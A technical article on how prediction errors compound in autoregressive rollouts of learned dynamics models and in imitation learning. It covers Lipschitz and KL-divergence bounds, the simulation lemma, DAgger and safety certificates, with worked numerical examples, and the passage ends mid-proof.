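# Compounding errors in autoregressive prediction, and the safety of sampled rollouts in control

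## How a model predicts by feeding on its own output

Autoregressive prediction forecasts many steps ahead with a model that can forecast only one. The model predicts the next situation from the present one, then takes that prediction as its input and repeats the process for as many steps as needed. Language models write text this way, a word or part of a word at a time, and some machine-learned weather models forecast two weeks ahead in steps of several hours. Engineers also use the method to control machines. A robot or a self-driving car can run a learned model forward for several possible actions and take the one with the best predicted result. But every prediction is slightly wrong and the next one starts from that error, so the machine may brake or steer for a situation that never occurs.

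### The recursion

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) describes the problem in terms that most of the field shares. The state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, and the action is whatever the controller does to the system. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A one-step model, f, predicts the next state from a state and an action. Engineers fit it to recorded triples of state, action and next state. A rollout is the trajectory produced by repeatedly applying f to its own output, and its horizon, H, is the number of steps.

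Suppose a car moves along a straight road. Two numbers make up its state, position in metres and speed in metres per second, and the action is its acceleration. Take steps of one second and ignore the change of speed within each second. Then the next position is the old position plus the speed, and the next speed is the old speed plus the acceleration. The car starts at position 0 with a speed of 20 and brakes at 4 metres per second squared for three seconds. The learned model has the rule for position exactly right but slightly overrates the brakes: each second it takes 4.5 off the speed instead of 4. From the measured state s₀, the rollout runs:

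ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀)

ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁)

ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂)

The hat marks a prediction. Only the first line contains a measurement.

| Step | Input to the model | Predicted state | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m, 20 m/s (measured) | 20 m, 15.5 m/s | 20 m, 16 m/s |
| 2 | 20 m, 15.5 m/s (predicted) | 35.5 m, 11 m/s | 36 m, 12 m/s |
| 3 | 35.5 m, 11 m/s (predicted) | 46.5 m, 6.5 m/s | 48 m, 8 m/s |

Given a correct input, this model predicts a speed that is half a metre per second too low and makes no other error. This is its one-step error, ε. After three steps, the real car is 1.5 metres further on and 1.5 metres per second faster than in the rollout. Underestimating both is dangerous for anyone in front of the car. This gap between the rollout and the true state is the compounding error. The position error comes entirely from feeding back a wrong speed, since the rule for position is correct.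 The model would therefore score perfectly on position in a test on recorded data, which supplies the true state at every step.

Lambert and colleagues write the general case the same way, with a new error inside every application of f, so each step is affected by all earlier errors. In the car, the speed error grows by a fixed amount each second. Errors multiply in some other systems and die out in others.

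Real controllers can rarely observe the full state directly. One camera image, for example, does not show the speed of the car ahead. A world model therefore builds an internal state from past observations and actions, and predicts how that internal state will change. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) find no consensus on what a world model is, and propose "compression modeling" of how the physical world changes state, under limited computing power. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a world model by its function, which is to predict what follows from an action. The choice of definition hardly affects the recursion. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) gives the same chain of equations, with compressed images in place of position and speed.

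### Means, random draws and denoising

Many one-step models return a probability distribution, for example that the next speed is probably 16, give or take 0.3. The user must then choose what to feed back into the model.

Feeding back the mean prediction takes the least computation. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call this "expectation" and note that small biases can compound quickly and that a single trajectory gives no indication of how good it is. The mean can also describe something that never happens. If a driver approaching an amber light will either brake hard or accelerate through, the mean of those two futures is a car that rolls into the junction at a middling speed.

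The alternative is to draw the next state at random from the predicted distribution, feed it back in to draw the state after that, and continue until the trajectory is complete, then repeat the process to get many trajectories. This is the kind of iterative sampling that matters for control. Chua and colleagues used 20 such trajectories, or "particles", and five neural networks, each trained on its own resampling of the data. The random draws represent noise in the system, while disagreement among the networks indicates where data are scarce. In one variant, each particle keeps the same network throughout, on the grounds that the laws of motion do not change partway through a trajectory. In the other, each particle uses a randomly chosen network at every step, which stops the differences between networks from building up along any one path.

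Even a perfect model's sampled predictions would spread out. If the amber-light driver really is unpredictable, that spread correctly reflects the uncertainty, and a single confident prediction would be a mistake. The predictions should be calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the truth about 90% of the time. Shahid and Fleming (2025) point out in *HopCast* that a model can be calibrated one step ahead and still need a sound way to carry its uncertainty forward before its later predictions are calibrated too.

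Researchers usually have to approximate the later distributions, because a bell curve passed through a nonlinear function is no longer a bell curve. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) keeps the mean rollout and lets the variance grow in proportion to the number of steps, ignoring how the dynamics increase or reduce it. *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) fits a bell curve at every step and passes its mean and spread through a local linear approximation of the dynamics.

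On four simulated tasks, Chua and colleagues found that a controller's performance depended more on the kind of model than on how uncertainty was propagated through it, and that more elaborate propagation schemes brought only minor gains. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) reports a larger effect of propagation method on a simulated pendulum with noisy observations. The mean-only planner did substantially worse than the others. The sampling planner did better with 16 draws than with 4 but stayed well below a planner that calculated the spread directly, and the gap widened with more noise. Results from one pendulum are thin evidence, but they suggest that ignoring uncertainty does more harm when there is more of it, and that a handful of draws gives a noisy estimate of it.

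Diffusion models add a different kind of repetition, because they make each image or weather map by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in stages. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) therefore count time in the environment, which advances from one video-game frame to the next, separately from denoising stages, which run from start to finish within a single frame. Only the finished frame goes back in as input for the next. *GenCast* (2023) describes a Google DeepMind weather model with the same structure. A 15-day forecast takes 30 steps of 12 hours, and each step takes a full denoising run.

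The word "iterative" can refer to two different processes. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) uses "iterative sampling" for denoising, whereas Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, use "iterative predictions" for feeding outputs back through time. Poor denoising increases one-step error, but denoising stages are not steps of a rollout. The robot planner in *WorldPlanner* (2025) runs three denoising stages for each predicted state, so counting them as rollout steps would overstate its horizon threefold.

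### Prediction error and policy error

Errors can also compound in a car that has no predictive model, even if every measurement is perfect. One example is a car whose policy comes from behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the recorded states and actions of an expert driver. A small steering error puts the car half a metre from the centre of the lane. The expert never drove there, so the training data contain no examples of what to do. The next action is worse, and the car drifts further.

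Both cases involve distribution shift, a difference between the states a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. In a rollout, the unfamiliar states are the model's own outputs. *SkipWorld* (2026) describes this mismatch, in which a model is usually trained on true histories but plans from predicted ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rollouts tend to become less realistic as they move further from states in the data. For the cloned driver, the unfamiliar states are actual positions on the road. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between errors that accumulate inside the model and errors amplified by actions that change the actual world.

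A fresh measurement removes a rollout's accumulated prediction error, because the next rollout starts from the measured state, but it doesn't correct policy error by returning a drifting car to the middle of its lane. To study prediction error, analysts compare two trajectories under the same actions and ask how much one step can increase the distance between them. For policy error, they ask how often the policy goes wrong in the states that its own actions produce, and whether it recovers.

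An open-loop controller carries out a fixed plan without taking new measurements, while a closed-loop controller chooses each action from the latest measurement. Some machine-learning papers use the terms differently. *SkipWorld* calls a rollout "closed-loop" because the model's predictions are fed back to it as input. No measurement enters the rollout, so a control engineer would call it open loop.

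### Where controllers use rollouts

The standard planning method is model predictive control. At each time step, the controller of Chua and colleagues rolls out candidate action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, executes only its first action, measures the new state and starts over. Each rollout follows a fixed list of actions, but the controller as a whole runs in closed loop. According to Lambert and colleagues, most such work uses predictions 20 to 30 steps ahead, with limited checking of the model's accuracy at that distance.

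Planners try many action sequences to find a good one. The planner that *Fast LeWorldModel* aims to speed up scores a large population of candidates over several rounds, and every candidate needs its own rollout. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) analyses another family of methods, which give each sequence a weight that shrinks exponentially with its predicted cost and compute the command from the weighted average. "Sampling" in these methods refers to the actions. The model may be deterministic, so a sampling-based controller need not sample states iteratively.

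Search makes prediction error more harmful than its average size suggests, because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Wang and colleagues name this as a central difficulty. For example, of five hundred braking plans, the one that looks best may well be the one for which the model most overestimates the braking.

Rollouts can also be used to train a policy. Alonso and colleagues had an agent collect experience in a real Atari game, fitted the world model to everything collected so far, trained the policy only on the model's rollouts, and repeated the cycle. Each agent took 100,000 actions in the real game, about two hours of play. Averaged over 26 games, the agents scored 1.46 times the human level, but the average over the middle half of the results was 0.64, so a few very high scores account for much of the overall average. A policy trained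 this way may not use the model at all once it is deployed. It can still retain the model's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues observe, and later measurements will not show which rollout they came from.

The last use is in a runtime safety filter, which takes the action that a policy proposes, predicts some way ahead and corrects the action if the prediction leaves the safe region. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) does this with several models at once and surrounds the predicted path with a tube of possible states. The tube can grow very large if the actions are fixed in advance, so the method includes a feedback rule in the prediction to account for the corrections the controller will make when the system strays.

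### What a certificate contains

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. In control theory, a certificate is a proof or statistical statement that a system stays within safe states, which is narrower than a regulator's approval of an aircraft for use. The certificate needs a stated property ("the car stays two metres clear of pedestrians"), failure probability δ, and set of assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

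Polymenakos and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which returns a bell curve for each prediction, wider where data are sparse. Assuming the real system behaves like a random draw from this model, they guarantee that the trajectory is in a chosen safe region with probability at least 1 − δ at each time step. Because the guarantee applies to each step separately, a 30-step plan with δ at 1% could have up to a 30% chance of leaving the region at some point. The bound accounts for how uncertainty spreads as predictions are fed back into the model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

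The certificate still has value, but like every certificate, it is conditional. Wang and colleagues ask that any strong safety claim also state its horizon and its remaining failure modes, and they warn that a finite benchmark without collisions does not prove that a model represents every relevant hazard. The same caution applies to a thousand rollouts without a crash, because each rollout shows only what the model predicts.

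When a controller that relies on rollouts fails, the cause may be the repetition, the sampling, or the system being controlled. If it is the repetition, any model that feeds on its own output becomes suspect over a long horizon, and a model that predicts the final state directly should do better. If it is the random draws, a rollout of means or a calculated bound should be safer than a set of samples. If it is mostly the system, the same ε could be harmless in a car settling to a steady speed and ruinous in a machine that has to balance.

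## When prediction errors grow: mathematical results

At each step of a rollout, the model adds a new error of at most ε, and the step stretches or shrinks the error already present. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If two cars a metre apart can end up at most 1.1 metres apart after the same action, L is 1.1.

### The standard bound

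Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps under the same actions. The next step multiplies that distance by at most L and adds at most ε:

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

A rollout from an exact measurement starts with e₀ = 0, so e₁ ≤ ε. Substituting gives e₂ ≤ ε(1 + L), then e₃ ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and so on:

error after H steps ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is about 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. At L = 0.9, every old error shrinks by at least a tenth per step, so the total never exceeds 10ε for a rollout of any length. The bound grows by ε each step when L = 1, and exponentially when L is greater than 1.

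Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound that also covers random models. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also showed that no tighter bound holds in general, because the error equals the bound when the real system multiplies its state by L at each step and the model does the same but adds ε.

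### Two ways to split the error

The derivation left open whose L it uses, the real system's or the model's. Write F for the real step and f for the learned one, and leave out the action, which is the same for both. The real system moves from s to F(s), while the rollout moves from ŝ to f(ŝ). One way to break up the difference is

f(ŝ) − F(s) = [f(ŝ) − f(s)] + [f(s) − F(s)]

The opening bracket applies the learned model to two different states, so it depends on the learned model's L. The other bracket compares model and reality on s, a real state. The alternative is

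f(ŝ) − F(s) = [F(ŝ) − F(s)] + [f(ŝ) − F(ŝ)]

Here L is the real system's, but the error bound ε must hold at ŝ, a predicted state that the real system may never have visited. *ATLAS* (2026) proves the bound with the learned model's L, and *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves it with the real system's. Asadi and colleagues could use whichever L is smaller because they required the error to stay below ε for every state and action.

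Engineers rarely know enough to apply either version of the bound. They usually test a one-step model on held-out data, meaning recordings kept back from training. This measures the average error on real states, but not the learned model's L or the value of ε on predicted states. *SJEPA* (2026) also concludes that a model can be adequate one step ahead and still diverge when fed its own output.

An accurate model can easily have steep slopes. Suppose we add a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.03 units to a perfect model. The error never exceeds 0.01, but the ripple's slope reaches about 2, enough to make a stable model unstable in places. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) found a similar problem in learned models of chaotic systems. Ordinary training gave moderately accurate velocities over most of the region where the system moves, but the Jacobians were completely wrong. A Jacobian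 is the table of slopes that describes how a small change in each input number alters each output number, so it governs how errors spread.

The true system's L could still bound the rippled model's accumulated error if the model's one-step error also stayed at 0.01 on the predicted states. Ordinary training does not ensure this. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) describes a learned model of Lorenz '63, a set of three equations whose trajectories keep circling through a butterfly-shaped region called the attractor. The learned trajectory started on the attractor and switched between the wings normally for a while, then moved downwards off the attractor and never returned. The paper's additional training signal improved accuracy on the attractor but did not by itself prevent such failures.

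A model with lower one-step error can have higher error over many steps. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based one-step model with a network that predicts the final state directly. On recordings of a trained policy controlling a simulated one-legged hopper, the one-step model had about half the squared error after one step, 0.045 against 0.082. After 100 steps, its error was 30.3, while the network's was 0.27. With random actions instead, the two models had nearly equal errors at 100 steps, so the reversal depends on the data as well as the model.

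### A worked example

A system whose state is a single number, starting at 1, can show how stability affects prediction error without any neural network. In the stable case, the true system multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step and the model multiplies it by 0.91. In the unstable case, the factors are 1.05 and 1.06. Both models are off by 0.01 after the first step.

| Steps | Error, true 0.9 and learned 0.91 | Error, true 1.05 and learned 1.06 |
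|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 6.95 |

In the stable system, the error peaks at about ten steps and then shrinks, because the predicted and true states both approach zero. In the unstable system, the error reaches about 7 when the true state is 11.5.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.06, the standard bound gives 2.9 after 50 steps, less than half the real error. The formula is correct, but this ε is too small. The model's one-step error is 1% of the state, so it grows with the state and reaches 0.11 on a correct input by the last step. A test near the starting state would miss this growth. Using ε = 0.11 throughout gives a valid bound of about 32, but this is far too loose.

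*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) uses a finer version, in which each step has its own error, multiplied by L once for every remaining step. For the example, this gives 6.95 exactly. Errors early in the rollout matter most when L is above 1, and late errors matter most when L is below 1. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary one-step training weights the errors at all steps equally.

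### Chaos and the price of extra steps

In a chaotic system, two almost identical states separate exponentially even if the model is perfect. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of that separation, and a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. A tiny gap grows roughly like e^(λt), so it doubles about every (ln 2)/λ ≈ 0.69/λ units of time. Real errors usually grow more slowly than the Lipschitz bound because λ is an average over a long trajectory, while the Lipschitz constant L is the most that any single step can stretch a gap.

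For Lorenz '63 with its usual settings, λ is about 0.9 per unit of time, so errors double about every 0.77 units. If a better model starts with a tenth of the error, its error takes ln 10/λ, or about 2.6 units, to reach the size at which the worse model's began, and it continues to grow at the same rate from there. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore extends the useful forecast by about 2.6 units.

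The standard bound behaves in the same way. The table gives the number of steps for which it stays at or below 1:

| One-step error ε | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no limit | 100 | 25 |
| 0.001 | no limit | 1,000 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | no limit | 10,000 | 72 |

When L = 1, making a model ten times more accurate lets it predict ten times as far ahead. When L = 1.1, the same improvement adds only about 24 steps, however accurate the model was to begin with. That is a small gain if each tenfold improvement takes far more data than the last.

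Better sensors don't remove this limit, because even a perfect model loses track of an unstable system if the starting state is measured imperfectly. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) includes an error in the starting state, which adds L^H times that error to the bound.

Learned models may also get the growth rates wrong. Lorenz '63 has a negative exponent of about −14.5, which describes how fast trajectories collapse onto the attractor. *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) trained networks on predictions many steps ahead and obtained values between −9 and −10, with no improvement beyond 40 steps. The networks also overestimated the positive exponent as the training horizon grew. Their errors therefore shrank too slowly in contracting directions and grew too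 fast in expanding ones, compared with the real system.

In a chaotic system, prediction errors stop growing once they are as large as the attractor. By then a single rollout no longer indicates where the system will be, although a good model's rollouts may still visit each region about as often as the real system does. For such a model, comparing distributions of trajectories makes more sense than comparing a single predicted state with the actual one.

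### Why errors in distribution add up

The usual measure for this comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each outcome, it uses the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to the probability the model gives it, and it averages these logarithms weighted by how often each outcome really occurs. It is zero if the model and reality agree, and infinite if the model rules out something that can occur.

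For sampled rollouts there is an exact rule:

KL(whole sequence) = average KL at step 1 + average KL at step 2 + … + average KL at step H

*VeriCache* (2026), a paper on making language models cheaper to run, proves in a few lines that the KL divergence between the real and model distributions over whole sequences is the sum of the average divergences at each step. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over real sequences turns each term into a KL divergence. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, show explicitly that every average is over true histories. Each term therefore compares the model with reality from the same real past, so accumulated drift doesn't enter and the per-step divergences add rather than multiply.

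This holds even in a system where distances grow exponentially. One example is a system that multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step and then adds a random jolt with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is correct except that it adds 0.01 too much each time. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is the squared gap between their centres divided by twice the squared standard deviation, which is 0.005 per step here and 0.25 over 50 steps. By then, the centre of the model's rollouts has drifted 11.6 away from the centre of the real trajectories, the full amount that the Lipschitz bound allows. But the instability has also amplified the random jolts, so the real trajectories have a standard deviation of about 26. The drift is less than half of that, which makes it hard to detect. KL divergence measures how easily someone could tell the two sets of trajectories apart, and this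 has no fixed relation to the distance between them.

A small KL divergence is useful in practice because it limits how much the probability of any event can differ between model and reality. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most √(KL/2), here about 0.35. Xu and colleagues use the inequality to limit the error in a plan's predicted reward. The square root makes this limit very loose for safety. If 1% of sampled rollouts end in a crash, the real crash rate could be as high as 36%. Reducing the limit to 0.001 would require a total KL of two millionths over the whole plan.

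The result also depends on noise. If the jolts in the example are reduced to 0.01, the total KL rises to 25. Pinsker's inequality then gives a margin above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Asadi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the real system moves its state up or down by one fixed amount and the model uses a slightly different amount. The KL divergence is infinite however small the difference between the two amounts, while the Wasserstein distance equals that difference. For a machine that behaves almost deterministically, the Wasserstein distance is usually more informative.

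Limited data add another dependence on the horizon H. Xu and colleagues prove that the KL error from having only n recorded trajectories must grow in proportion to H/n in the worst case. Their upper bounds require a limit on how far the model can underestimate the probability of anything that happens. This is a strong condition for safety work, where the most worrying model is one that gives almost no probability to a rare accident.

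The exact rule for KL applies to rollouts that sample each state. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, point out that a model trained on squared error learns only the average next value, so its trajectories vary too little when the system is random.

### From prediction error to predicted cost

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong the total predicted cost of a fixed policy can be. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the model has the costs right, and that it misplaces at most a share p of the next state's probability. After t steps, up to pt of the probability may be in the wrong place, and it can cost up to 1 per step there. Adding these amounts over the horizon gives

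error in total cost ≤ p·H(H − 1)/2

The square appears because an early mistake can affect every later step. Bounds for policies that imitate an expert can contain the same square. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) derives a cost bound with two quadratic terms, one of which becomes linear when the model predicts several steps at once.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof counts some of the damage twice, since a model can't misplace more than all of the probability. They track the share on which model and reality still agree. At least 1 − p of it survives each step, so at least (1 − p)^t remains after t steps, and the bound becomes

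error in total cost ≤ H − (1 − (1 − p)^H)/p

With p = 0.01 and H = 50 steps, the old bound on the total cost is 12.3 and the new bound is 10.5. With H = 500, the old bound is about 1,250, although the total cost cannot exceed 500. The new bound is 401, and no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions.

Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example that translates easily into a safety problem. In the safety version, a machine has a 1% chance per step of failing permanently, with a cost of 1 for every step afterwards, and the model gives failure zero probability. The model's one-step predictions are 99% accurate while the machine is working. Over 50 steps, however, the real machine fails about 40% of the time and has an expected cost of 10.5, while the model predicts zero. Because the model rules out failure, no rollout sampled from it would contain one, and the KL divergence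 is infinite.

Lobel and Parr show that if a planner picks the policy with the lowest predicted cost, that policy's real cost can exceed the best achievable cost by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the cost of the chosen policy and overestimate the cost of the best one. This result requires the bound to hold for both policies, including in states that the recorded data barely cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the average error on recorded data instead of the worst-case error. This version needs an extra term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data, and that term can be large for a planner that searches for unusual actions.

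### What worst-case bounds leave out

These results all describe the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. One reason is that errors can cancel. Fifty independent errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.07 at L = 1, where the bound is 0.5. At L = 1.1 the typical total is 2.6 and the bound is 11.6. Cancellation helps less there because the earliest errors have grown too large for later ones to offset. It doesn't help at all if the model errs in the same direction every time, as in the example of the car whose model overestimated its brakes.

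A more serious weakness is that L reflects only the direction in which errors grow most. In one simple system, the state is two numbers. Each step multiplies both by 0.9, then adds the second number's old value to the first. Both eigenvalues, the factors by which a linear system stretches the directions it does not turn, are 0.9, so any disturbance eventually dies out. But a single step can enlarge an error by a factor of up to 1.53, because any error in the second number is also added to the first. With L = 1.53 and ε = 0.01, the standard bound after 50 steps is about 30 million. If the model adds an error of 0.01 to the second number at every step, the actual error levels off at about 1. Lambert and colleagues saw errors level off similarly when they trained networks on stable linear systems.

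Measuring the stretch over several steps at once avoids much of this exaggeration. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* uses such an estimate to monitor a model, but does not treat it as a certified constant. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) reports that a training penalty can slow error growth by reducing amplification in the directions the errors take, sometimes without changing the largest eigenvalue. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) measures the new error added at each step separately from the amplification of earlier errors, which helps engineers tell whether a model needs better accuracy or better stability.

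The bounds also describe a rollout that receives no new information. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, an exact measurement every five steps keeps the prediction error below about 0.06, whereas the bound after 50 steps without a measurement is 11.6. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) relies on this kind of feedback. Its policy outputs several actions at once, but the robot executes only the first before it measures again. Measurement cannot undo an action already taken, however, so a car that had to start braking twenty steps ago gains little from learning its exact position now.

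## When a policy's own mistakes lead it astray: imitation learning

A cloned policy that leaves the expert's path, like the car that drifted from the centre of its lane, tends to make further mistakes. Researchers dispute how fast the damage grows with the length of the task. Theorems give answers from no growth to exponential growth, depending on their assumptions.

### The survival argument

In the best-known estimate, each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and no failure can be repaired, so the chance of getting through H steps without a failure is (1 − e)^H. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this estimate to argue that language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time must eventually go wrong.

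| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even on these terms, future progress depends on how fast e falls. A tenfold cut in e allows ten times as many steps at the same risk, as with prediction errors in a system where L is 1.

The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. The chance of a clean run is always the product of the chances of getting through each step, given no failure so far. The formula also assumes that these chances are all equal. Suppose instead that half of all tasks are easy and never cause a failure, while the other half are hard and cause a failure at 2% of steps. The average failure rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, because the failures cluster in the hard tasks. The formula can also be too optimistic, if failures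 become more likely as a task goes on.

The ability to recover from errors changes the result more. Suppose a system leaves the right course in 1% of steps and, once off course, has a 10% chance per step of getting back. In the long run it is on course about 91% of the time, however many steps it takes. A programmer who runs the code and fixes what breaks can recover in this way, as can a driver who drifts and corrects, but a driver who has hit a pedestrian cannot undo the collision. For accidents, the survival formula is a reasonable first estimate if e is the chance of an accident per step, not the chance of a small error that the driver can still correct.

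### The square of the horizon, and DAgger

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem for behaviour cloning in 2010. A cloned policy that picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits would make εH mistakes on average over H steps if its mistakes didn't affect later states. But the first mistake may lead to a state outside the training data, and in the worst case the policy is wrong at every step from then on. Adding this up over the horizon gives roughly εH²/2 mistakes on average, which grows with the square of H, as in the simulation lemma.

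If ε is 0.1%, we would expect 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps when testing on the expert's own recordings, but the worst case is about 5. Over 200 steps, the two figures are 0.2 and about 20. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell showed mistakes can accumulate this fast in a system with only three states.

A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner runs its policy and records the states it reaches. The expert then labels each state with the action it would have taken. The policy trains on the new and old examples together, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds the training data include the half-metre drifts that the policy produces, along with the right steering for each. A later method, Data as Demonstrator, applies the idea to prediction models.

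How much DAgger helps depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's error bound is proportional to μH, where H is the horizon. On a wide, empty road μ is small, and the bound grows linearly with H. On a cliff road one wrong turn can lose all the remaining reward, so μ can be as large as H and the bound becomes quadratic. The guarantee is therefore weakest where mistakes are fatal, which is also where nobody would want to let an unfinished policy drive to collect its errors.

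### When longer tasks cost nothing extra

For more than a decade the square looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed that much of it came from the analysis. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss, which penalises a policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. It is the usual way to train language models, and it targets the same per-step KL divergences that add up over a sequence. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, they bound the learner's shortfall by a constant times

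R · log|Π| / n

H does not appear in the formula, where R is the range of the total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations.

A counting argument shows why this is possible. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert at some point in at least 2% of complete runs. The chance that it matches the expert in all 1,000 demonstrations is at most 0.98^1000, which is less than two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them fits all the demonstrations is below 0.2%. So the learner can be confident that whichever policy fits the demonstrations will match the expert from start to finish in at least 98% of new runs, regardless of how long the runs are. In each of the remaining runs, the policy can lose at most R.

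In the survival argument, e is a fixed property of the model, but here it falls as the demonstrations get longer. A policy that reproduces 98% of complete 1,000-step runs must have an error rate of about 0.002% per step along the expert's path. Longer demonstrations contain more steps, and each step is another chance to detect a bad candidate policy. This requires demonstrations as long as the task, so the result does not cover a policy that trains on short runs and then has to complete long ones.

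The bound has other conditions. The expert's own policy must be among the candidates, and the same policy, with the same parameters, must serve at every step. Fitting a separate policy for each step multiplies the number of candidates and brings back a factor of H. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If each step can earn or lose up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, which is still slower than quadratic growth. If the expert acts partly at random, even linear growth may be unattainable. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is then unavoidable without some further condition resembling recoverability.

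They tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and on the Atari game Beam Rider, varying the length of the task and scaling the reward to match. The gap between learner and expert did not grow with task length, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly. In simplified experiments on text generation, performance was again largely independent of length, although the results were less clear. These text results are some evidence against a simple exponential decline in language models. But the experiments measured how well a model imitates, not whether an assistant can recover from a mistake halfway through a long task, so they leave the assumption about repair untested.

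### Why continuous actions are harder

The counting argument relies on exact matches between the learner's actions and the expert's. A chess move or a word either matches or doesn't, but a steering angle is a real number, so the learner can come very close without matching. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case. A learner sees n noiseless samples of an unknown curve whose slope never exceeds 1. It can estimate the curve to within about 1/n but has no chance of hitting the exact value at a new point. Every run then departs from the expert's at the first step, and the outcome depends on whether that small gap closes or widens.

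It would be natural to expect it to close in a stable system with a competent expert. Simchowitz and colleagues assume about as much stability as one could ask for. The effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. They then construct a family of such problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states as small as ε by collecting enough demonstrations, and yet, for at least one problem in the family, the cost of running the learned policy is at least a constant times

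1.05^H · ε

This continues up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and how curved the policy is allowed to be. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. More data can compensate, but it takes a lot. In one case the theorem covers, the error on the expert's states falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so holding the bound constant takes four times as many demonstrations for every 14 extra steps.

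The result covers every learning method that uses only the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning with a known reward. It restricts only the learned policy, which must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any noise the policy adds must not depend on the state. If the system itself can be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth of 2^H for any policy, without these restrictions, in systems with enough state variables.

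The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version, the state is a pair of numbers, x and y, and the controller can add to each at every step. Without the controller, system A turns x into 1.5x + 0.75y and y into −0.75x. This is stable even though x is multiplied by 1.5, because a positive x makes y negative, which then lowers x. System B turns x into −0.875x + 0.75y and sets y to zero, which is also stable.

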